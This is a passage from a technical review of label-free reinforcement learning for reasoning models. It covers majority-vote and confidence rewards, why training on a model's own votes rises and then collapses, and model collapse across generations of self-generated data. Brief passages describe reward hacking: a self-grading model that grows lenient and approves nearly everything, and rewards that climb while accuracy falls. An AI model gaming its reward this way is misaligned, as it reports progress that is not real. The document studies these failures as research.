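3. A solution earns a reward of 1 if it ends in that answer and 0 otherwise.
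4. Reinforcement learning on 32 of the solutions makes the rewarded ones more likely and the others less likely.
5. The updated model writes new solutions, so the next vote can produce a different label.

As a formula, the reward for solution y is

r(y) = 1 if answer(y) = most common answer, otherwise 0

The learning algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If five of eight solutions agree, those five each get a weight of +0.77 and the other three each get −1.29. If all eight agree, every weight is zero and the question has no effect on that update.

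Confidence rewards don't need a final answer to compare. Let p_t be the model's distribution over the next token at position t, H its entropy, L the length of the solution and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Two common rewards are

entropy reward = −(1/L) Σ_t H(p_t)

self-certainty = (1/L) Σ_t [−ln V − (1/V) Σ_v ln p_t(v)]

The bracket in the second formula is the KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the model's own. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses the entropy reward by itself, and *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) does the same with self-certainty. *No Free Lunch* (2025) describes rewards of this kind as measures of how concentrated the model's output distribution is. They can still disagree, as a choice among three tokens shows:

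| Next-token probabilities | Entropy reward | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | −1.10 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.90 | 0.24 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.11 | 1.98 |
| Almost 0.5, almost 0.5, 0.000001 | −0.69 | 3.97 |

In the last row, the model gives two tokens about the same probability, yet self-certainty is highest there because it depends heavily on how close to zero the other tokens' probabilities are.

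### A vote of three

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one with probability p. A vote of three picks the correct answer if all three samples are correct or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = p²(3 − 2p)

If training fits the winning answers fully, this becomes the model's new probability of answering correctly, and the formula applies again in the next round. For example, out of 100 questions, 70 might start at p = 0.60 and 30 at p = 0.40.

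| Round | 70 questions | 30 questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 54% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 59% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 62% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 66% |

Accuracy climbs towards 70%, although the model's preferred answer doesn't change on any question. Always giving the preferred answer would have scored 70% from the start. If 30 questions were at 0.60 and 70 at 0.40 instead, the same training would lower accuracy from 46% towards 30%.

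The average also doesn't show the decline on the 30 questions. The chance that five samples include a correct answer falls from 92% to 41% after four rounds.

More votes speed up both movements. With 101 votes instead of three, one round moves a probability of 0.60 to about 0.98 and one of 0.40 to about 0.02. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error in the voted answer. The vote may miss the model's most probable answer, a risk that falls exponentially as the number of votes grows. That answer may also be wrong, which extra votes can't correct.

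The threshold of one half applies only when there are two possible answers. With more than two, the correct answer only has to be the most common. If it has a probability of 0.20 and sixteen wrong answers have 0.05 each, a vote over many samples will almost always pick it.

### Gains on reasoning tests

Zuo and colleagues trained separately on each set of test questions and measured accuracy on the same set. The table gives pass@1 before and after training.

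| Starting model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH500 (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking mode | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains on MATH500 came close to those from reinforcement learning with the true answers to the same questions. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* reports that training with self-certainty matched GRPO with reference answers in mathematics and sometimes carried over better to other tasks, such as writing code.

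Part of the improvement in base models probably comes from learning to finish an answer in the expected form. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the easiest MATH500 problems, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% and the average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. The limit was 3,072 tokens, and many of the original responses had probably run on until they hit it. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* notes that base mathematics models often fail to follow instructions and score near zero before training, which makes their gains look large.

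A trained model can sometimes beat the starting model's own majority vote, which is impossible in the vote-of-three example. On a set of competition problems, He and colleagues report that a majority vote over 1,024 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time before this training, and a single sample was right 68.1% of the time afterward. They conclude that training lets the model solve a broader range of problems. The model uses the same parameters for every question, so what it learns on one, such as how to finish within the limit, can change which answer wins on another. The result doesn't establish new knowledge in the sense used here, because an answer that loses the vote may still appear often among the 1,024 samples.

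Zuo and colleagues also ask why training works on AIME 2024, where the vote picked the correct answer for only 37% of problems at the start. They point out that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct, partly because of what they call "lucky hits", where an answer gets the right reward even though the vote was wrong. For example, if a model gives eight different wrong answers and the vote picks one of them, the other seven correctly get a reward of zero.

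This figure overstates the quality of the labels. If all eight answers are wrong, scoring them against an answer key would give each a reward of zero, so all the GRPO weights would be zero and nothing would change. The vote gets seven of the eight rewards right, but the resulting update still pushes the model towards a wrong answer.

### The effect of one update and of many

He and colleagues analysed vote-based training mathematically, starting with a single update. They consider reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model. If training kept the label fixed and continued to the best possible result, the probability of every solution ending in the majority answer would be multiplied by e^(1/β) before rescaling. A majority answer with total probability p would then move to

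p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a probability of 0.40 would become 0.64 after one round and 0.83 after two. In practice the model takes one gradient step before voting again, so the probability rises less than this in each round.

Their theorem states that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 if the majority answer stays the same in every round and every update raises its probability. The second condition isn't quite enough as stated, since the probability could rise by ever smaller amounts and level off below 1. The proof uses a stronger version, in which each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the best result for that round. If every update covered the whole distance, the gap between the probability and 1 would eventually be multiplied by about e^(−1/β) each round, which is about 0.37 for β = 1.

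In the limit, the model always gives the majority answer, but the solutions that reach it keep their relative probabilities. If only two solutions reach that answer, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25.

To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained on one problem at a time, with 1,024 votes per step. On all four problems they tried, the majority answer never changed, and its probability rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps.

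The first assumption is harder to defend with fewer votes. The main experiments used eight, so the winner of a close vote could change from one round to the next. Even a correct answer with probability 0.60 loses 35% of the time when there are only three votes. The main experiments also left out the penalty, and the theorem treats each question separately. The theorem therefore predicts the direction of training better than its speed or its effects across questions.

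For other confidence rewards, He and colleagues only sketch a proof, which works when a more probable solution always earns a higher reward. Self-certainty doesn't meet this condition, because an improbable solution can score highly. They argue that self-certainty still sharpens the model because it favours peaked distributions.

### Early gains and later losses

He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. Early in training, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote worked as well as rewarding true answers, or better, on three sets of competition problems. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model's answers increasingly agreed with each other but were wrong.

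The experiments varied the temperature, batch size, number of votes and penalties, and compared five rewards, including majority vote, self-certainty and entropy. Accuracy rose and then fell under nearly every setting, and the choices mainly affected when it fell. Accuracy collapsed within 180 steps with 32 votes per problem and took up to 220 steps to collapse with 16, while training with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data. Combining the most stable settings postponed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or four passes. Self-certainty was a partial exception, since changing the number of votes neither made it collapse nor improved it much.

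In contrast, Wang, Wang and colleagues found that going from 16 to 64 votes made training steadier for a small Qwen model on 83 competition problems. More votes make the labels more consistent. This helps while most labels are right, but it also pushes the model harder towards a wrong answer when that is its most common one.

The five rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution produced very short answers, and rewarding low entropy produced repetitive text. Performance declined more slowly with votes and self-certainty. The voting reward depends only on the final answer, so repeating a predictable phrase does not increase it.

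Wang, Wang and colleagues saw a similar difference when they trained five models on six sets of test questions. Training with the entropy reward collapsed in 11 of the 30 combinations, compared with three for TTRL. They scored the final version of each model rather than the best one because a user without reference answers wouldn't know when to stop training. On a set of mathematics exam questions, TTRL lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 39.5% to 10.9%, although that run isn't counted as one of the three collapses.

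### Changes on individual problems

He et al. tested whether training corrects mistakes by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems from MATH500, one at a time. The reward was the average log-probability of the solution's tokens. After 100 passes, the model's greedy answer had changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model grew more certain of the answer it already had, whether right or wrong.

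In the two that became right, the sample with the highest reward was usually correct, even though greedy decoding at first gave a wrong answer. This can happen when the most probable whole solution begins with a less likely token, as in the earlier example with tokens A and B. Sharpening can therefore correct a wrong greedy answer without outside information.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems when a model trained on a whole test set at once. Across three models and two sets of mathematics problems, the models were right from start to finish on 44.5% of problems, got worse on 21.6% and learned only 0.7%. The results varied greatly between models on MATH500:

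| Model | Got worse (%) | Newly learned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Llama's average accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, because gains on problems it could already solve outweighed the losses. Qwen3-4B could lose little accuracy because it was already consistently right on about three quarters of the problems.

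The losses are worse than the vote-of-three example would suggest. On the MATH500 problems that Llama got worse at or never mastered, the correct answer won about 58% of votes early in training and almost none by the final third. The most popular answer therefore changed on many problems, contrary to the first assumption of He and colleagues' theorem. One likely reason is that when the vote is close, a few unlucky votes can put a wrong answer ahead, and later rounds then reinforce it. Lin and colleagues also suggest that training on hard problems makes the model worse at easier ones.

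Wang, Wang and colleagues report a milder outcome for the same Llama model on the same problems. The trained model solved about 90% of the problems that its majority vote had solved before training, as well as some new ones. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Wang, Wang and colleagues used a different learning algorithm with added safeguards, and because a problem can still count as solved even if the model's accuracy on it falls.

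### Why wrong labels can help on other problems

Training on a wrong answer makes the model worse at that question, but it can still make it better at others. He et al. chose six MATH500 problems on which the most confident solution was usually wrong and trained on each one separately. In every case, the model went from wrong to right on two problems outside the training data.

They had reason to expect this on those two problems. The model had also come to answer both correctly when it trained on them directly, so its most confident solutions to them were already mostly correct. Becoming more decisive on one question can also make the model more decisive on others. Suppose training doubles the log-odds between the two leading answers on every problem. A wrong answer that leads by 0.60 to 0.40 on the training problem then rises to 0.69, and so does a right answer with the same lead on another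 problem. Whether this helps on the other problem depends on which answer the model already favours there, not on whether the training label is correct.

A larger test used 32 problems from DAPO-17k, chosen because a vote over 64 samples had confidently picked a wrong answer to each. One or two labels were right in a few early training steps, and none were right after 100 steps. The model's scores on AIME 2024 and a second competition set still rose.

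He and colleagues attribute this to local overfitting, in which the model memorises 32 answers without much change to its general behaviour. That explains why training did little harm elsewhere, but not why scores improved. The improvement must come from something that carries over, such as greater decisiveness or better formatting. Training on random labels would help show how much the votes contributed.

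### Dataset size and starting model

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but accuracy fell with 512 or more. When they repeated the smaller sizes with three random seeds, none of the 32-problem runs collapsed and all of the 512-problem runs did.

Training on 32 problems also moved the model less, to a KL divergence of 0.057 from the starting model, about half the value for 512 problems. GRPO may contribute to this, because its weights are zero once every solution to a problem ends in the same answer. With only 32 problems, the model soon reaches that point on nearly all of them, while a large dataset keeps supplying problems on which the solutions still disagree.

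He et al. conclude that a model can safely be trained on its own votes for a small set of test questions. In their example, training on 40 competition problems raised accuracy on those problems and on AIME 2024 without a collapse.

But even when the dataset is small, wrong labels can lower accuracy on the questions in it. When Wang, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the model's answers became almost unanimous while nearly all the labels were wrong, and accuracy on those problems fell to zero. All four label-free methods they compared collapsed with this model on this test. He and colleagues saw no such harm from training on 32 wrongly labelled problems because they measured accuracy on other problems.

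How long voting stays reliable also depends on the starting model. On DAPO-17k, the rewards from voting stopped agreeing with the rewards from true answers by about step 40 for the base model Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. A 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on reasoning written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept the agreement above 80% throughout. Larger models didn't last longer. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model stayed stable for longer than the 4-billion-parameter one.

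He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse to predict how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with true answers. They define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with the true ones. At that point, nearly every solution reaches the majority answer, and that answer is wrong. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from true answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. Finding the collapse step as defined requires reference answers, because the rewards must be compared with the true ones, although He and colleagues describe the test as needing none.

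### Removing the wrong labels

If wrong labels cause the decline, removing them should prevent it. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this by training Qwen3 base models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on DAPO-17k in three ways: with true answers, with majority votes, and with majority votes but zero weight on every question whose label was wrong.

Training on votes alone improved accuracy at first, but accuracy then fell quickly. The share of correct labels had already begun to shrink before the sharp fall. Wrong labels made wrong answers more common, so those answers won more of the later votes. Masking the wrong labels kept performance stable. The same pattern appeared with Phi-4-mini-instruct, a model from another family, and on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie.

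Removing the wrong labels was the only change, so this result is stronger evidence about the cause than the curves that rise and fall together. The masked version still needs reference answers, though, because the researchers found the wrong labels by comparing them with the true answers.

Votes also lagged behind true answers in average accuracy over six mathematics tests:

| Qwen3 base model | Before training (%) | Majority vote (%) | True answers (%) |
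|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 14.9 | 23.2 | 26.7 |
| 4 billion | 14.7 | 32.0 | 41.1 |
| 8 billion | 25.4 | 36.5 | 44.6 |

The study's stated aim is to maximise the score of the best version saved during training, so a later collapse does not lower that score.

Masking helped on 17,000 problems, while 32 wrong labels did no visible harm to other problems. These findings are compatible because a few wrong labels mostly affect their own questions, but with thousands of them the model starts to learn wrong habits that apply across questions.

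### When confidence tracks correctness

Training on the model's own votes raises accuracy on a question if the model's most common answer is correct, and lowers it if that answer is wrong. Training on confidence helps only if the model's more confident solutions to that question are also more accurate. The effect on average accuracy depends on how many questions improve, how many get worse, and how far accuracy on each can still rise or fall.

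Good calibration makes a model's votes useful, but training on them makes the model overconfident. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.60 on each of 100 two-answer questions, and that favourite is right on 60 of them. The model is perfectly calibrated, and a single sample is right 52% of the time (60 × 0.60 + 40 × 0.40 = 52). Training on the majority vote moves accuracy towards 60% and confidence towards 100%. If the favourites were right on only 45 questions, accuracy would start at 49% and fall towards 45%.

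Vote training can lower accuracy even when confidence separates the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong. Suppose the model's favourite answer has a probability of 0.90 on 50 easy questions, where it is always right, and 0.60 on 50 hard ones, where it is always wrong and the correct answer has the other 0.40. Confidence ranks every right favourite above every wrong one, giving an AUROC of 1. But if vote training makes the model always give its favourite answer, accuracy rises from 90% to 100% on the easy questions and falls from 40% to 0% on the hard ones, so overall accuracy drops from 65% to 50%. The model is then equally certain on all 100 questions, and its confidence no longer separates right from wrong. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* justifies its reward by a high correlation between confidence and accuracy, but a high correlation across questions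 doesn't rule out this loss of accuracy.

In this example, training only on questions where at least 80% of the votes agree would avoid the damage and raise accuracy to 70%. Several newer methods use internal signals more selectively or keep more of the information in them. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) questions whether raising average self-certainty leads to lasting gains, and compares solutions at several levels of certainty before deciding which feedback to use. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a majority label discards all information about the other answers, one of which may be correct.

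These refinements still depend on the model's own distribution. Wang, Wang and colleagues point out that without outside supervision, it is generally impossible to tell whether a decisive majority is right. A split vote shows that the label might change with another sample, but a unanimous vote looks the same whether the shared answer is right or wrong, and on the AIME 2025 problems the shared answer was almost always wrong.

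## Why long training on self-generated data can collapse

Researchers use the word "collapse" for two failures. A model that trains on its own votes or confidence can lose accuracy within a single run, because its mistakes affect the rewards for its next answers. A series of models, each trained on text written by the one before, can lose rare content over the generations. Passing only a limited amount of text from each model to the next is enough to cause this second failure, even without rewards.

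### How problems pull each other towards one answer

In He and colleagues' experiments, training on majority votes was stable with small sets of problems but failed with large ones. In extreme cases, a model gives the same answer to every problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) traces both observations to the parameters that the problems share. A theory that treats each problem separately can't explain either one.

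In Ding's model, each problem has two possible answers, + and −, and the vote is over three samples. Let p be the probability of +. A sampled + wins the vote unless both other samples are −, so it earns the reward with probability 1 − (1 − p)². A sampled − earns it with probability 1 − p². The difference is 2p − 1, and the average update to the log-odds of +, known as the drift, is proportional to

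F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

On each problem, the drift moves the model towards the answer it already gives most often. The drift is 0.048 at p = 0.6, peaks at 0.096 when p is about 0.79, and falls to 0.043 at p = 0.95.

Now let N problems share one parameter, v. The log-odds of problem i are

z_i = u_i + λv

where u_i affects only that problem and λ is the strength of the shared influence. In a language model, v could be a preference for short answers or for a particular number. With step size η, the average change in z_i per training step is

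(η/N) F(z_i) + ηλ² × (average of F over all problems)

The first term is the problem's own sharpening, which shrinks as N grows because each problem comes up less often. The shared term doesn't shrink, because every problem contributes to v.

If half the problems start at p = 0.6 and half at p = 0.4, their drifts cancel. If sampling noise then raises every problem's log-odds by 0.1, the drifts become +0.058 and −0.037. Their average is now positive, which pushes every problem further towards +. When the problems start at 0.9 and 0.1, the same shift gives drifts of +0.068 and −0.076, so the average is negative and pushes them back. A shared shift grows only while the model is uncertain about the problems, with p between about 0.21 and 0.79.

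The outcome depends on whether the problems become confident in their separate answers before the shared push overwhelms them. More problems mean slower individual sharpening and more time for the push to grow. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F* / F(a)])

Here δ is the size of the initial push from sampling noise, a is the starting log-odds of each problem's favoured answer, F(a) is the drift at that point, and F* is the peak drift, 0.096. For λ = 0.1 and a = 0.5, the favoured answer has probability 0.62, F(a) is 0.058, and the logarithm in the denominator is 0.51. The numerator is about 2.64 in Ding's simulations, which gives a critical number of about 514.

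### Simulations and a small Transformer

Simulations with these values, including real sampling and voting, gave a critical number of 536. The majority was right on 80% of problems at the start. Accuracy stayed near 80% well below the critical number, but well above it, accuracy fell to 50% while the reward rose to 0.999, because every problem ended with the same answer.

Raising λ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the critical number from 5,750 to 60, close to the predicted relationship. Making the batch 16 times larger only about doubled the critical number. When every problem started outside the uncertain range, no answer flipped in any run, even with ten times as much training.

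In Ding's simulations, increasing the votes per problem from 3 to 16 made training safer by raising the critical number from 548 to 1,557. This conflicts with He and colleagues' finding that more votes bring collapse sooner.

Ding also trained small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, to judge whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. The networks learned briefly from correct answers and then from their own votes. One ordinary network never collapsed with 16 training problems but always did with 512 or more. A modified version subtracted the output for the same digits with the two halves swapped, which cancels any bias shared by all inputs. It collapsed in none of 168 runs, but when Ding added a strong shared bias back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared bias causes the collapse.

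The theory was much less successful at predicting which networks would collapse. Ding measured each network before self-training and put the values into the simulator. The simulator's prediction matched the outcome of most runs for 71% of the 154 combinations of network and training-set size. Always predicting collapse would have matched 73%. The average predicted chance of collapse was 46%, but 71% of runs collapsed. The predictions were still good at ranking risky runs above safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.87.

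Part of the error comes from changes in the links between problems during training. Sharpening the model's answer to one problem can also strengthen its existing preferred answers to other problems, which protects against collapse. In one network, this protection, measured relative to each problem's effect on itself, fell from 0.42 to 0.07 within a single pass through the data. Such changes were small in the ordinary networks and can't explain the errors there. One of these networks initially had almost no potential for a shared push to grow, yet it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the theory is a plausible explanation for the dataset-size effect but does not provide a usable safety limit.

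### Keeping more than one answer alive

Ding tried to prevent collapse by adding a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across problems. With a large enough bonus, none of 24 Transformer runs ended up giving the same answer to every problem, but accuracy still fell to about chance. The networks had learned a confident, balanced rule unrelated to the task.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, studied a bonus for rare answers to a single problem. In their theory, preventing collapse with groups of G samples requires a bonus strength above 1/ln(G − 1), or about 0.37 for 16 samples, if the training algorithm adds the bonus before dividing rewards by their standard deviation. Adding it afterwards requires a bonus two to three times as strong. In their tests of vote training on MATH500, a bonus added before the division prevented collapse and raised pass@32,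 but pass@1 was lower than without the bonus.

Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration that treats all answers alike leaves their ranking unchanged, which explains that trade-off. Such a bonus can keep a correct minority answer among the samples, where an outside check could find it, but it can't make that answer more common than the wrong majority answer.

Training can also collapse when a model grades its own answers. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a grader that comes to approve almost every response. When the same parameters are used to write and grade the answers, training can increase the reward by improving the answers or by making the grader more lenient. Once the grader approves nearly everything, the reward no longer separates good answers from bad ones.

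### Limited samples favour answers already seen

Models lose some variety even when an outside check supplies correct rewards. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses questions with several correct answers. It uses "over-sharpening" to mean any update that lowers the probability of a correct answer, which is narrower than sharpening in general.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.50, another correct answer 0.10 and a wrong answer 0.40. A group of eight samples misses the rarer correct answer 43% of the time. Suppose one such group contains the common correct answer five times and the wrong answer three times. The table compares the best fit to that group under Fan and colleagues' formula with the ideal result from unlimited samples. Both include a penalty of strength 1 for moving away from the starting model.

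| | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Unlimited samples | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Eight samples, rare answer missing | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The rare answer never appeared, so it gets no reward and loses probability to the common one. The next group is slightly less likely to include it. Fan and colleagues show that this suppression occurs when the sampled correct answers are more probable than the sampled wrong ones, so the suppression mainly affects questions the model already handles well.

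Their guarantee that unlimited samples raise the probability of every correct answer applies only to the end point of ideal training with a penalty. An ordinary gradient step raises the logit of a likely correct answer more than that of a rare one, even on average, so more samples alone may not preserve variety.

A small classifier showed the same tendency. Fan and colleagues trained it on examples of Persian cats and rewarded both "Cat" and "Persian" as correct. It always ended up using only one label, determined by early sampling noise. Larger groups delayed this but did not prevent it. Training on Persians also made the classifier worse at recognising Siamese cats, which it never saw during training, especially when the two breeds had more similar features.

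*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) measured how often neglected answers recover. In 832 of 900 simulated runs, some kind of answer became so rare, despite earning the same reward as the others, that the average group contained less than one example of it. Only 2.6% of these recovered within the next 200 updates.

One remedy is to give more weight to correct solutions on hard questions. Fan and colleagues multiplied the weight of each correct solution by the number of failures in its group. With this weighting, Qwen3-14B averaged 78.8% pass@8 on six mathematics tests, compared with 76.4% for ordinary GRPO and 77.0% for the best alternative. These are the best scores reached during each run, so they don't show whether the remedy prevents a later decline.

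### Losing rare content across generations

Suppose a fact appears in one of every 10,000 documents a model writes. A sample of 10,000 documents has a 37% chance of omitting it, and if it does, a new model trained only on that sample can't learn the fact. Later models can't recover it from their predecessors' text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits Shumailov and colleagues (2024) with documenting how each generation loses more of the rare material until the output becomes repetitive.

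Collapse can be shown mathematically by fitting a bell curve to a fixed number of samples, drawing new samples from the fitted curve, and repeating. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates Shumailov and colleagues' result that the curve's width eventually shrinks to zero. Its centre also drifts, so the remaining samples may be far from the original data. This happens because each fit uses a limited number of samples and the random errors accumulate, as they do in repeated fine-tuning on a few answers.

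In *Collapse of Self-trained Language Models*, Herel and Mikolov (2024) made GPT-2 fail much faster by updating it on one piece of its own text at a time. In their printed example, the model was repeating nearly identical lines by step 100, and by the end of the run at step 133 it produced only repetition. Models collapsed sooner when they were larger or the learning rate was higher. The experiment updated a single model continuously, so it doesn't show what happens when each generation starts afresh. They also sampled at temperature 0.8 from the 500 most likely tokens, and these settings sharpen a model on their own.

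### Keeping the real data

The classic experiments discard the original data after the first generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that this is unrealistic because model-written text usually accumulates alongside older text. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Each model generated a new dataset as large as the original, and the researchers then trained the next model from scratch on either that dataset alone or all the data so far.

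With replacement, the loss on test stories rose from one generation to the next for every model size and at both sampling temperatures. With accumulation, it stayed level or fell. The accumulated datasets were larger, so the researchers also tried replacing the data with equally large amounts of new synthetic text. The models still got worse, but more slowly. The benefit of keeping the original stories therefore didn't come only from having more data.

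A simple linear model explains the difference. In generation i, the newest batch makes up 1/i of the accumulated data, so its noise shifts the fit by about 1/i and adds about 1/i² to the squared error. These additions have a finite sum, π²/6. Taking the first model's error as 1, the approximate errors are:

| Training data | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Newest text only, fixed amount | 10 | 100 |
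| Newest text only, growing amount | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All data so far | at most 1.55 | at most 1.63 |

Accumulation limits the error but may not preserve every detail. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models to generate faces, accumulation kept major differences between faces, but accessories such as glasses disappeared and the error still rose slowly. For the bell curve, Qiao and colleagues cite a result showing that accumulation preserves about 98% of the variance on average with 100 samples per generation, but only 84% with 10. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) summarizes later work more cautiously, reporting that enough human data can prevent or weaken collapse.

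### Imperfect verifiers and biased selection

Developers often filter model-written data before training on it. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a verifier that accepts data close to its own estimate of the truth. They prove for linear regression that filtering reduces random error but pulls the model towards the verifier's estimate. One round of filtering and retraining helps if the reduction in random error outweighs the verifier's bias. Over many rounds with enough data, the model converges to the verifier's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong.

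Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 10.5 and the model starts at 9. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's estimate, the model moves to 9.75, 10.125 and 10.31, and settles at 10.5. Its error falls from 1 to 0.125 in two rounds and then rises to 0.5. A stricter verifier would bring the model to 10.5 sooner but wouldn't change where it ends up, so the model converges to the true value only if the verifier is unbiased.

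Yi and colleagues saw similar patterns outside regression. They started with an image model trained on 500 handwritten digits and repeatedly filtered its output with a separate network, the verifier. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits, the images improved quickly and then levelled off, while weaker verifiers led to an early plateau or a decline. They also fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, for 15 rounds on the one-eighth of its news summaries that best matched human-written references. Scores rose and then stabilised, whereas without filtering they fluctuated around the starting level.

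This theory assumes a fixed verifier. When a model selects its own training data, its preferences change along with its answers, so no independent estimate keeps it from drifting. Even a fixed filter may need to measure task success to prevent collapse. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two models with about seven billion parameters on their own text for ten generations. Compositionality, the regular way language builds meaning from parts, rose and then fell. Filtering for task success sustained it, but random filtering did not.

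Biased selection can also cause collapse even when all earlier data stay in the training pool. Qiao and colleagues prove that variety still shrinks to zero if every round keeps the new samples closest to one target. For example, suppose each round draws samples from a bell curve, keeps the half nearest its centre, and fits a new curve to all the data collected so far. The kept half has only about 14% of the variance of the full sample. If each round adds as much selected data as there was original data, 57% of the original variance remains after one round, 14% after ten and 2% after a hundred. The variance keeps falling because the narrower data make up a growing share of the pool.

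Qiao and colleagues tested this with image generators whose filters used small, skewed sets of real images as a reference. The table shows an error score after ten rounds (lower is better).

| Selection method | CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 96 |
| Closest to the average reference image | 116 | 87 |
| Matching the spread of the reference images | 115 | 92 |
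| Best method using shared references | 71 | 69 |

Biased selection was worse than random selection on CIFAR-10 but better on faces, so a skewed reference set isn't always harmful. The shared references combined information from ten holders of real data. These experiments left the original training images out of the growing pool, so they don't directly test the theorem about keeping real data.

### What applies to a single round of fine-tuning

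Ding's feedback loop requires new votes as the model changes. If a developer takes the votes once and fine-tunes on the winning answers, the labels stay fixed, so a shared push can't grow by changing them. Because the problems share parameters, an existing bias towards one format or answer can still spread from problem to problem during that round.

The sampling effect that Fan and colleagues describe can begin with the first update in reinforcement learning. But the rare answer in the example fell only from 0.10 to 0.09, and would take many updates to disappear. In raw self-training on exact samples, such losses cancel out on average.

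Results from models trained from scratch apply less well to fine-tuning. A model trained from scratch can't learn material missing from its dataset, but fine-tuning starts from parameters that still reflect earlier training, so a short round should remove less. Error also grows steadily over generations only if training is repeated, and even 15 rounds need not cause a clear decline, since scores stayed flat in unfiltered training on news summaries.

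One round of training can still do damage. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a small model trained on another model's unchecked arithmetic answers did worse than the model that wrote them, even with 50 times as much training data. Training only on the correct answers nearly doubled accuracy. Yi and colleagues' trade-off between random error and bias also applies to a single round, at least in the linear case they analyse. It explains why a flawed filter can help the first time but harm a model when developers keep using it.

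## What an outside check on correctness adds

An outside check can show that a model's most likely answer is wrong, which the model's own votes and confidence can't do. Training on checked answers can therefore make a correct answer that was unlikely more probable than a wrong answer that was likely. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice, and some argue that reinforcement learning with checked answers also mostly sharpens the model's existing preferences.

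### Training on the answers that pass

A model might give three answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, where only the last is correct. On average, one in ten samples is correct, and checking against an answer key removes the rest. The training target is then the model's distribution conditioned on being correct. In this distribution, wrong answers have probability zero, and each correct answer has its original probability divided by the total probability of all correct answers. Here the third answer's target probability is 1. The average first training step on the kept answers raises its logit by 0.9η and lowers the other two by 0.7η and 0.2η, where η is the learning rate.

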